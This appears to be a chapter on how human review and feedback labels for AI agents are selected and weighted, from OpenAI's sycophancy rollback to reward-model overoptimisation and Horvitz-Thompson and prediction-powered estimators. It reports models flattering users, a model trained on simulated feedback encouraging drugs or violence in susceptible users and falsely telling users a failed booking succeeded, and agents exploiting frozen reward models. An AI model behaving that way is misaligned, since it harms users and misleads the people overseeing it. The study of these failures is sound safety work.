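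Adding a reward signal can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up a share $w$ of the total reward, flattery wins when $2w>1-w$, that is, when $w$ exceeds one third. Below that share, training still favors the frank answer, so a modest increase in $w$ can be enough to switch it to the flattering one. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals.

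Several checks missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with these results despite the testers' doubts. This comparison could hardly have caught the flaw, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the model had just been trained to get.

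Users' preferences probably explain more of this episode than selection does. OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and that preference would remain even if every user had rated every answer. The ratings would also still be short-sighted, since people rate advice when they read it, not after following it. Selection may have added to the effect if people who discussed personal matters were also more likely to rate, as they seem to be on Meta AI. But OpenAI hasn't said who supplied the ratings or how often, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much selection contributed.

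Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and would let behavioral problems block a release even when user tests look good.

### When a few users reward bad behavior

Five months before the rollback, a simulation showed how such training can go wrong for a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some users were susceptible, meaning that they approved when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others approved of sound advice.

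When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and encouraged the harmful behavior, while advising everyone else properly. It did this even when the descriptions of susceptible users didn't call them gullible. Training favored treating the two groups differently because doing so earns the most approval.

Such behavior barely affects averages, and a random sample of 100 conversations would include only two susceptible users on average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the original. Reviewers would do better to sample separately from conversations with signs of dependence or distress, if they can identify these conversations.

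The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly helped. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. But in a setting where the agent booked tickets and the booking tool failed, the agent trained without this filter learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk them out of the trip.

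Here too the harm comes from what users reward. Selection could make it worse. If the susceptible 2% of users rated ten times as often as the rest, they would supply 17% of the ratings.

No real people took part in that experiment, but Han and colleagues later ran a live test on Meta AI. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to versions that gave hearts no weight, a low weight or a higher one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the low weight and 28% with the higher one. The tone became more bubbly, and both versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety in offline tests.

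Too much of this training also made the model keep adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This probably reflects when users give feedback more than what they like. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the policy learned to say goodbye. Han and colleagues dealt with the problem by balancing the rewards. Their overall reaction rates can't show whether the model also treated susceptible users differently.

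### Complaints in the conversation itself

Users who never click a rating button may still write "that's not what I asked". Cursor already turns users' responses into rewards for its coding agent, and several research groups have looked for such feedback in ordinary chat logs. It is far more common than thumbs ratings. In Cider Chat, *Reading Between the Lines* could estimate users' sentiment from their follow-up messages in about 67% of conversations, while thumbs ratings covered 2%. But only about 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive.

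The other third of conversations had only one user message. Some of those users had what they needed and others had given up, and the log looks the same in both cases. Reading follow-ups instead of relying on clicks therefore still produces a selected sample, because it covers only the users who kept talking.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labeled the feedback in 108 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Satisfied users have less reason to write again, so this doesn't necessarily mean that most answers were bad. Praise was not always a good sign, since the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many came from users encouraging the model to break its safety rules.

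Automatic detection adds further selection. Using a prompt written by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had found in these conversations.

They then tested whether complaints are a good guide to what a model should learn. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 prompts that had drawn complaints and to 20,000 random ones, and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, trained on the results. On WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, the random prompts gave better scores in all four comparisons, though three of the differences were under one point. On MT-Bench, which is easier, the complaint prompts helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral. Complaints therefore had no consistent advantage over random selection as a trigger for choosing prompts, like several of the automatic triggers in earlier experiments. Letting GPT-4o-mini read the complaint before it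 rewrote the answer raised three of the four scores on MT-Bench but lowered all four on WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reach a more favorable conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). They argue that the feedback was useful but the automatic judges failed to detect its value. They had two models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision fixed what the user had complained about. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

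| Model that revised the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer when only the complaint had led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The complaints led to many more fixes. But when only the revision that used the complaint had solved the problem, the judge often preferred the other revision or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges tend to favor changes of style over corrections of substance, and that a model is worse at judging the problems it can't fix by itself. The reward-model ensembles have the same blind spot, but a user's complaint comes from outside the ensemble.

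In real conversations, human annotators agreed only slightly with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which weakens that evidence. The more reliable evidence comes from 2,000 answers in which the team had planted an error, such as a reversed condition in a program, where the kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of fixes from 86% to 96%, but when only one answer fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the rate of fixes by about three percentage points.

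These results concern single revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test it. Their explanation could account for some of Liu and colleagues' poor results, since that study used a reward model and GPT-4 for scoring. This is a conjecture until someone repeats the training with better judges.

Not every complaint should change how the agent treats everyone. An automatic filter classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to all users who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, like a request for a vegan version of a recipe. When a complaint does apply generally, a review process can show it to reviewers next to the answer, so they know which line of a long answer to check.

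## Deciding when to review as the agent changes

Training changes the agent's policy, which changes the episodes it produces, so a sample that was representative last month may not be representative now.

Suppose a coding agent edits a live database directly in 5% of its episodes, and 20% of those episodes fail. Its other episodes fail 4% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 4.8%. A random sample of 1,000 episodes gives the reward model about 50 labels for direct edits. If the reward model scores these edits slightly too high, further training might raise their share to 40%. The overall failure rate would then be 10.4%, even though the failure rate for each kind of episode hasn't changed. Direct edits would also appear in 40% of the episodes the reward model scores, but in only 5% of those it was trained on. A developer can adjust the earlier sample's figures for the new mix, but not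 for behavior that appeared after the sample was taken.

### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested gathering all the labels at the beginning, rather than throughout training, and then training the policy on the finished reward model. A program supplied about as many labels as usual (5,000 instead of 5,500 on the Atari games).

These agents did poorly. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The Pong agents that avoided losing points but never scored came from this test, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The early clips probably explain this, because an untrained player misses most balls and almost never wins a point. Its clips show that missing is bad but rarely show a point being won.

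A reward model trained alongside one agent can reward the wrong behavior when it is used to train another. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs with 6,800 labels, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the agent and the reward model together on any of the nine games. It worked much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agents found loopholes and their predicted reward climbed while their true score collapsed. The labels had covered the first agent's behavior, and the new agent presumably behaved differently as it learned. When labeling continued during training, scores sometimes dipped, but new labels could penalize an exploit once it became common. The team found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

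Labels therefore need to keep coming, though not at a constant rate. On the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. After $T$ million frames of training, the labeling rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5}{5+T}$$

The rate halves by 5 million frames and falls to a tenth by 45 million. Once $T$ is large, each doubling of the training time gets about the same number of labels. This schedule suits an agent that changes quickly at first and slowly later, but is less suitable if the agent's behavior changes suddenly late in training, for instance because developers give it a new tool.

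People rarely follow such a schedule exactly. The team suspected that the contractors' uneven pace concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the games. If someone labels 500 pairs in one afternoon and none for the next two days, all 500 describe nearly the same policy. The team also traced one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who did not follow the usual schedule. Spreading the same hours of review across the training run takes little extra effort and avoids the problem.

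### Choosing from recent episodes

Even labels that arrive on time can describe old behavior. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so the agent needs less new experience. If the clips for review come from the same store, many show what earlier versions of the policy did. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named and measured this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

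In their simplest example, an agent has to cross an open square from one corner to the opposite one, with only eight comparisons to learn from. Two common selection rules, random choice and disagreement among reward models, both tended to pick clips from places the current policy rarely visited. On three simulated walking and running tasks, the current policy also gave a low probability to the actions in the clips the standard method chose. Labels for such clips may make the reward model more accurate on average across all situations, but they do little for the next update of the policy.

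Hu and colleagues suggest that this is why elaborate triggers often do no better than random choice. Their explanation may hold for algorithms that draw clips from a long history, but it does not fit the early Atari experiments, where the clips came from fresh episodes and choosing them by disagreement still had no consistent advantage.

The remedy is to choose clips only from the latest episodes. The standard method drew clips from a pool of 100 episodes, while the new one chose at random from the last 10 for most tasks. The team also made recent experience half of the policy's training data, and used a program to cut each labeled clip into many shorter ones to get more training data. The table shows final scores, with standard deviations, over five runs in which a program supplied the labels.

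| Task | Labels | Disagreement, 100 episodes | Recent episodes and other changes | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |

The new method had the higher average on every task, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on the walking task. Recency seems to account for a good part of the gain, since changing only the pool of clips also improved results considerably on three tasks. The method also did better in a small test on the cheetah task with 100 human labels, though the researchers did the labeling themselves.

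In another experiment, agents learned less from the same number of labels when 20% or 50% of the comparisons used clips from the agent's whole history than when all of them used clips from recent episodes. A pool of five episodes did not always work better than a pool of ten, perhaps because clips from so few episodes look alike and comparing them provides little information.

### What recent episodes leave unchecked

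A short bound explains why recent labels are efficient. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error in the situations that the current policy visits. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and let $\alpha$ be the average error that the algorithm adds when it estimates long-run reward. Hu and colleagues show that the average error in the estimated value of the policy's actions is at most

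$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. Errors in situations the policy never visits don't appear in the formula, so labeling those situations can't reduce the bound.

But the bound covers only the current policy, which the next update will change. Suppose an agent stopped deleting users' files three months ago, after reviewers penalized it for doing so. Recent episodes contain no deletions, so a reward model trained only on recent labels may stop penalizing them. The agent could then start deleting files again, and reviewers would find out only afterward. Average scores on walking tasks would not reveal this kind of failure. Reviewing a few old or deliberately constructed episodes is therefore a useful check on the reward model, even if those reviews do less to improve the current policy.

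Developers can also review recent episodes while keeping the old labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of using old and new labels over four rounds of training. In each round, the latest version of a small language model answered 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model labeled the answers in place of humans. The team then trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it. Training the reward model on every round's labels produced the best policies. A mixture of old and new labels, no larger than a single round's set, did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Keeping all the labels therefore seems to help mostly because it provides more training data.

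Christiano and colleagues instead trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight. The two findings are compatible because the newest labels make up a quarter of the data after four equal rounds, but would make up only 2.5% after 40. A developer with a long history could keep the old labels and give the new ones more weight.

The same experiment shows how late reviews can harm the policy. With only one round of labels, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, while policies from later rounds stayed above zero. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four. If each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover, even with new labels. Restarting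 each round from the original model was most reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

The Atari agents recovered more easily, perhaps because their labels arrived during training, before the agents had firmly learned an exploit. Wolf and colleagues added labels only after 6,000 steps of optimization. Both experiments used small models and mostly simulated labels, so they can't show how much a large agent's policy can safely change between reviews. They do suggest timing reviews by how much the policy has changed instead of by the calendar. A developer can measure that change without labels.

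### Reviews that follow earlier finds

Many teams send reviewers wherever earlier reviews found failures. Reviewers find failures only where they look, so this schedule can reinforce itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the same feedback loop in software that sends patrols to the areas where police have recorded the most crime.

The model is an urn of balls in two colors, one for each area. The color of the ball drawn decides which area an officer patrols, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on chance and on the starting counts. With one ball of each color at the start, an area's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the rates differ even slightly, such as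 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

The model applies to review by analogy. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of type A tasks and 10% of type B tasks. Reviewers divide their time in proportion to the failures they have recorded, starting with ten of each type. By the standard that Ensign and colleagues use, which is attention in proportion to the true rates, type A should get two thirds of the reviews. If we leave out chance, the recorded failures $n_A$ and $n_B$ satisfy

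$$\frac{n_A}{10}=\left(\frac{n_B}{10}\right)^{2}$$

where the exponent is the ratio of the two failure rates. The table shows type A's share of the reviews, with and without a correction.

| Reviews so far | Type A's share, uncorrected | Type A's share, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | 67% | 58% |
| 4,800 | 90% | 66% |
| 19,800 | 95% | 66% |

The uncorrected share reaches the right value after 250 reviews and keeps rising. It is also very slow to reverse. If, after 4,800 reviews, a new version of the agent starts failing on 30% of type B tasks, type B becomes the bigger problem. But it has only 90 recorded failures, compared with 810 for type A, so it would take about 540,000 more reviews before type B got half of the reviewers' attention.

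The correction is to ignore some of the finds, in proportion to how often reviewers look in that place. If 90% of reviews go to type A, the program drops 90% of the failures found there and 10% of those found in type B. Let $s$ be type A's share of the reviews and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the failure rates. The expected number of failures that each review adds to the count is then

$$s\,\lambda_A(1-s)\ \text{for type A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-s)\,\lambda_B\,s\ \text{for type B}$$

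Both expressions contain the factors $s$ and $1-s$, so the counts grow in the ratio of the true rates no matter how the reviewers divide their time. The program needs to drop finds only from the count used to allocate reviews, and the reward model can still learn from all of them. Dividing each type's failures by its number of reviews would also avoid most of the problem, as long as every type keeps getting some reviews.

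Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and the other with 379, and their estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Without the correction, it ended up with all of them, even though old records gradually disappeared from the urn. With the correction, its share settled near 56.7%. The correction also worked with the prediction model behind PredPol, a commercial product, but the results were noisy.

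Crimes that residents report also help, because the police learn of them whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries had equal weight, the team's formula would put the first area's share at about 60%, close to the right value. But the formula assumes that people report crime at its true rate. Users' complaints could similarly guide which episodes humans review, though users volunteer feedback much less evenly than the formula assumes.

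Patrols in this model don't reduce crime, whereas training on the failures that reviewers find usually makes those failures rarer. Training should therefore weaken the feedback loop for an agent, but only if the review schedule responds to current failure rates. A schedule based on a running total of failures would keep sending reviewers to a problem that the developers fixed months ago.

### Labels that outlive the model

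Labels are expensive, so teams often reuse them to train the next model. This works less well if an earlier model chose which examples to label. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) had three types of text classifier pick examples by standard uncertainty and disagreement scores. They then trained each type on its own choices, on the other types' choices and on random examples.

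Classifiers beat random selection in 60.9% of the comparisons when they learned from examples they had selected themselves, but in only 37.5% when another type of classifier had selected the examples. Most differences were small, but some were not. On a set of customer reviews, one type of neural network reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples, 74.9% with examples it had selected by disagreement, and 65.2% with examples another type of network had selected in the same way.

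On a second task, finding names in text, the chosen examples usually helped both kinds of model. These classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, and the percentages should not be applied to current agents. The mechanism is still plausible, because a trigger targets one model's weaknesses and its successor may have others. Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked worst when they came from a different model lineage than the policy, which is consistent with this. Labels on randomly chosen episodes are not tied to one model in this way, though they still become outdated as behavior changes. A team that expects to replace its model should therefore record which version produced each episode and, if a trigger chose it, which model supplied the score.

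### How current pipelines refresh labels

How often developers can refresh a language model's labels depends partly on logistics. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical contract with a labeling company as six weeks of weekly batches. Developers often throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hope the model will improve by week four or five. They may have to book labelers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so they can't just postpone the work until a better model is ready. By contrast, Cursor's coding agent, which learns from users' reactions, completes a cycle in about five hours.

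Because human labels take so long to collect, developers use "on-policy" loosely to mean data from the current family of models. Lambert considers such data important for RLHF but notes that the need for it is "not well documented".

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. After each release, the team samples new conversations, has people compare responses, retrains the reward models and uses them to train the next version.

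To build the sample, a program first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, then prunes prompts that closely resemble each other. Stratified sampling then matches the mix of the remaining conversations to actual traffic or to set targets. For example, no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% must be first turns. For reinforcement learning, the team favors prompts on which the model's responses have low or widely varying scores.

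Even fresh conversations are slightly out of date, because in training the new model writes only the last reply, and an earlier version wrote the model's previous replies. Nie and colleagues accept this mismatch because simulating whole conversations is difficult, and they rely on recent prompts and short cycles to keep it small.

In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight releases increased both the number of users who engaged with the characters and how much they engaged. The team did not test a version with old labels for comparison, so the tests can't show how much refreshing the labels contributed. More engagement doesn't necessarily mean users were better off.

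Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its responses higher than version 11's in 70.7% of cases, above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it did so in only 43.7%. After release, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic on which the reward model had trained. Fresh labels had not prevented this, but the low result on prompts from a second source had been a warning sign.

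Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two figures as a sign of trouble and try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and increased engagement again. Since the limit is based on one failure in eight releases, another team would have to determine its own limit.

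## Weighting reviewed episodes to correct for selection

A team that reviews unusual episodes more often than routine ones can still estimate how often its agent fails overall, as long as it knows each episode's inclusion probability, which is the chance that the episode was selected for review. The team gives more weight to reviewed episodes with lower inclusion probabilities. These weights work well for measuring an agent, but they can be useless or even harmful for training a neural network.

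### One divided by the inclusion probability

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. Each reviewed episode counts as one divided by its inclusion probability $\pi_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated number of failures among all episodes is

$$\hat T=\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A failing episode with a 10% chance of review adds 10 to this sum if it is reviewed and 0 if it isn't. On average it adds 1, the same as it would if people reviewed every episode.

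Suppose that in the running example of 1,000 episodes, people review a random 50 of the 100 unusual episodes and a random 50 of the 900 routine ones. On average, they find 20 failures among the unusual episodes and 2.5 among the routine ones, a raw failure rate of 22.5%. But each unusual episode had a 1 in 2 chance of being reviewed, and each routine one had a 1 in 18 chance. Multiplying the 20 failures by 2 and the 2.5 by 18 gives 40 and 45, which add up to the true total of 85, or 8.5% of all episodes.

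When episodes are drawn at random within fixed groups, this is the same calculation as in stratified sampling. Weights are more flexible because every episode can have its own probability of review, for example one that rises with a monitor's score. The program has to save each probability when it makes the draw, since nobody can reconstruct it after the monitor or the review budget has changed.

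### Episodes with no chance of review

If a trigger sends reviewers all 100 unusual episodes and nothing else, each reviewed episode had a 100% chance of review and counts once. The weighted estimate is therefore 40 failures in 1,000 episodes, or 4%. The raw rate of 40% was much too high, but the weighted estimate is too low because it omits the 45 failures among routine episodes, which had no chance of review.

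Reviewing a small random sample as well corrects this bias. Suppose the trigger picks 80 unusual episodes out of 1,000, and people also review 20 drawn at random from the other 920. Each triggered episode counts once, and each random one counts 46 times because it represents $920/20 = 46$ episodes. If reviewers find 32 failures in the triggered part and 1.15 on average in the random part, the weighted total averages $32+1.15\times 46\approx 85$ failures.

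That is only the average. In any one draw, the estimated failure rate depends on how many failures reviewers find among the 20 random episodes. It is 3.2% if they find none, 7.8% if they find one, and 12.4% if they find two.

| How the team chooses 100 episodes | Raw failure rate | Weighted estimate, on average | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 8.5% | 8.5% | 5.2 |
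| 50 unusual, 50 routine | 22.5% | 8.5% | 5.4 |
| 80 by trigger, 20 at random from the rest | 33% | 8.5% | 9.3 |
| 100 by trigger | 40% | 4.0% | 0 |

The trigger alone would pick the same 100 episodes every time, so its estimate has no margin of error, but it is wrong. The mixture of 80 and 20 is right on average but so imprecise that a single day's estimate is nearly useless. If the agent doesn't change, pooling 30 days reduces the margin of error to about 1.7 points.

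Large weights cause the imprecision. Giving more reviews to the random share avoids tiny inclusion probabilities, and is usually better than capping the weights. With a cap of 20 instead of 46, the margin would fall to about 4 points, but the estimate would average 5.5%, three points too low.

### When a program picks episodes one at a time

Many triggers choose an episode, wait for its label, update their scores and then choose again from the remaining episodes. An episode's overall inclusion probability then depends on labels not yet collected, so it is very hard to calculate. But $q_m$, the probability of drawing the $m$-th episode from those remaining at that step, is known.

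With $N$ episodes in the pool, ordinary importance weighting would multiply each result by $1/(Nq_m)$. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that this gives the wrong answer when the program never picks the same item twice. At each step, the weighted result estimates only the failures still in the pool and leaves out those that reviewers have already found. If a program picks from the 1,000 episodes at random, the estimated failure rate averages 8.1% after 100 reviews but falls to 4.3%, about half the true rate, after all 1,000.

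The remedy is to add the known results back in at each step, and then to adjust the weights so that early picks don't count more than late ones. Farquhar and colleagues call the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. After $M$ reviews it is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m L_m,\qquad v_m=1+\left(\frac{1}{r_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $L_m$ is the result of the $m$-th review, such as 1 for a failure, and $v_m$ is its weight. At step $m$, $N-m+1$ episodes remain, so $r_m=(N-m+1)\,q_m$ is the probability of the pick divided by its probability under uniform random selection. The bracket is zero when $r_m=1$, which gives a weight of 1, and negative when $r_m>1$, which gives a weight below 1. The last fraction makes the correction weaker as reviews cover more of the pool. Once people have reviewed every episode, $M=N$ and every weight is 1.

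The table shows the weights for 100 reviews from a pool of 1,000.

| Chance of the pick, compared with random | Weight as first pick | Weight as last pick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as likely | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Equally likely | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half as likely | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| One fiftieth as likely | 45.1 | 50.0 |

LURE is unbiased only if every remaining episode has some chance of being picked next. A trigger that always picks the highest-scoring episode doesn't meet this condition, but it can easily be changed to pick a remaining episode at random with a small probability at each step.

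The precision of the weighted estimate depends on the scores used to pick episodes. If the chance of picking an episode were exactly proportional to its loss, the estimate would be exact after any number of reviews, but that requires knowing the losses in advance. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, LURE varied no more than the raw average on handwritten digits, where the selection rule was good at finding hard images. It varied widely on a toy regression problem with a poor selection rule.

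The evidence is mixed for agents that write text. The gains Berrada and colleagues reported with language models came from this kind of weighting. But *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that LURE methods designed for classifiers did no better than random sampling when the model had to write out its answers. Sampling at random within groups of similar difficulty did better than sampling at random overall, but only on questions whose answers a program could reduce to a standard form.

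### Why the correction can hurt training

A developer can also put the weights into the training loss, the quantity that a model minimizes as it learns. Reviewed episodes then influence the model as if they had the same mix as all episodes. This improves training for simple models. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to data that did not quite follow one, choosing which points to label with a rule that favored unusual ones. Those points pulled the unweighted line away from the best fit for the whole pool, but adding weights gave a line nearly as good as one fitted to every label, using only a few labels.

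They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. Here the weights made the network slightly but significantly worse on new images, even though they removed the bias from the training loss. In three variations of the experiment, including one with pictures of clothing, results with the weights were similar to or slightly worse than results without them.

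This happened because a second bias pushed in the opposite direction. A flexible model can overfit, meaning it fits its training examples better than new ones. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes it too high. In the digit network the two errors were of similar size and partly cancelled, so correcting the selection bias left the full error from overfitting. The straight line could hardly overfit, so it had almost no opposing error to cancel the selection bias. On the clothing pictures, overfitting was so much larger than the selection bias that correcting the selection bias could make little difference.

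The effect of weighting also depends on the model. Each data point affects the whole of a fitted line, so the fit is a compromise between common and rare cases, and the weights determine the balance. In a neural network, an example mostly affects the output for similar inputs, and a large network can often fit both common and rare cases.

Reward models are large neural networks, so the result is a warning for anyone who trains them on selected episodes. But it applies only by analogy, because the experiments used small image classifiers, not models of human preferences.

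Weighting can also defeat the purpose of a review. A team that reviews 50 unusual and 50 routine episodes may want the reward model to learn a lot about unusual ones. With Horvitz-Thompson weights, the unusual half of the labels would have only 10% of the influence. Without the weights, however, a reward model trained mostly on failures may rate ordinary work too harshly.

It makes sense to correct every estimate of how the agent behaves, but to test the correction before using it in training. Farquhar and colleagues see little downside to weighting an evaluation, because the model isn't being fitted to the reviewed items. For training, a team can fit one reward model with weights and one without, then compare them on a separate random sample. The correction is more likely to help if the model overfits little or the data is very unbalanced, and it matters less if the training episodes also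 differ from real use in other ways.

### Combining predictions with human labels

Weighting uses only the episodes that people reviewed, but an AI judge can assess all of them cheaply. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method called prediction-powered inference in 2023 that starts with the judge's total and corrects it, using a random sample of human labels to estimate the error.

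Suppose an AI judge flags 80 of 1,000 episodes as failures. Of those flags, 65 are correct and 15 are false alarms, and the judge misses another 20 failures. People review 100 episodes chosen at random and find, on average, 2 missed failures and 1.5 false alarms. Each counts ten times because people review one episode in ten. The average estimate is therefore $80+20-15=85$ failures, which is the true number and a failure rate of 8.5%. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 if the team ignores the judge, so using the judge reduces the error more than doubling the number of reviews would.

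The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is bad, but it may not become more precise. A judge with 60 false alarms and 25 misses makes as many errors as there are failures, and relying on it fully gives a slightly larger margin than ignoring it. One solution is to rely on the judge only partly, by multiplying its contribution by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, suggest 1 for a strong predictor and 0.5 as a cautious choice. In the example, the margins in percentage points would be:

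| AI judge | Judge ignored ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 misses, 15 false alarms | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 25 misses, 60 false alarms | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Rare failures are a hard case for this method. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, a judge that is wrong about 1% of episodes makes ten errors for every failure. Relying fully on that judge would make the estimate much less precise.

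### Sending people where the predictions are doubtful

The human labels don't have to come from a simple random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case its own chance of review, $\pi(X_i)$, which is higher where the model is less sure. Their estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i)+\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right)$$

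The model predicts $f(X_i)$ for every case. The indicator $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person reviews the case and 0 if not, and $Y_i$ is the person's answer. The formula is Horvitz-Thompson weighting applied to the model's errors instead of to the results themselves. If the model always predicts zero, it reduces to the 1952 method, and if every case has the same chance of review, to prediction-powered inference. If $e=Y-f(X)$ is the model's error, the variance is

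$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^2\,\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\right]$$

The first term would remain even if people reviewed all $n$ cases, since those cases are themselves a sample. The second term is large where the model is wrong and people rarely review cases. The best rule therefore makes the chance of review proportional to the typical size of the model's error.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US presidential election. A model used each person's age, education, party and other details to predict whether they approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. To reach the same precision, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference, which uses the same predictions but picks people at random. The predictions alone would therefore have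 reduced the number of answers needed by around 80%, and choosing whom to ask added little. The choice mattered more in census data on age and income, where the method needed over 60% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference.

Weighting is risky when a model is confident and wrong. If an episode has a 0.1% chance of review and the judge has missed a failure in it, reviewing it adds 1,000 failures to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the targeted rule with a uniform one. If people can review 10% of episodes and half of those reviews are assigned uniformly at random, every episode has at least a 5% chance of review, so no weight exceeds 20.

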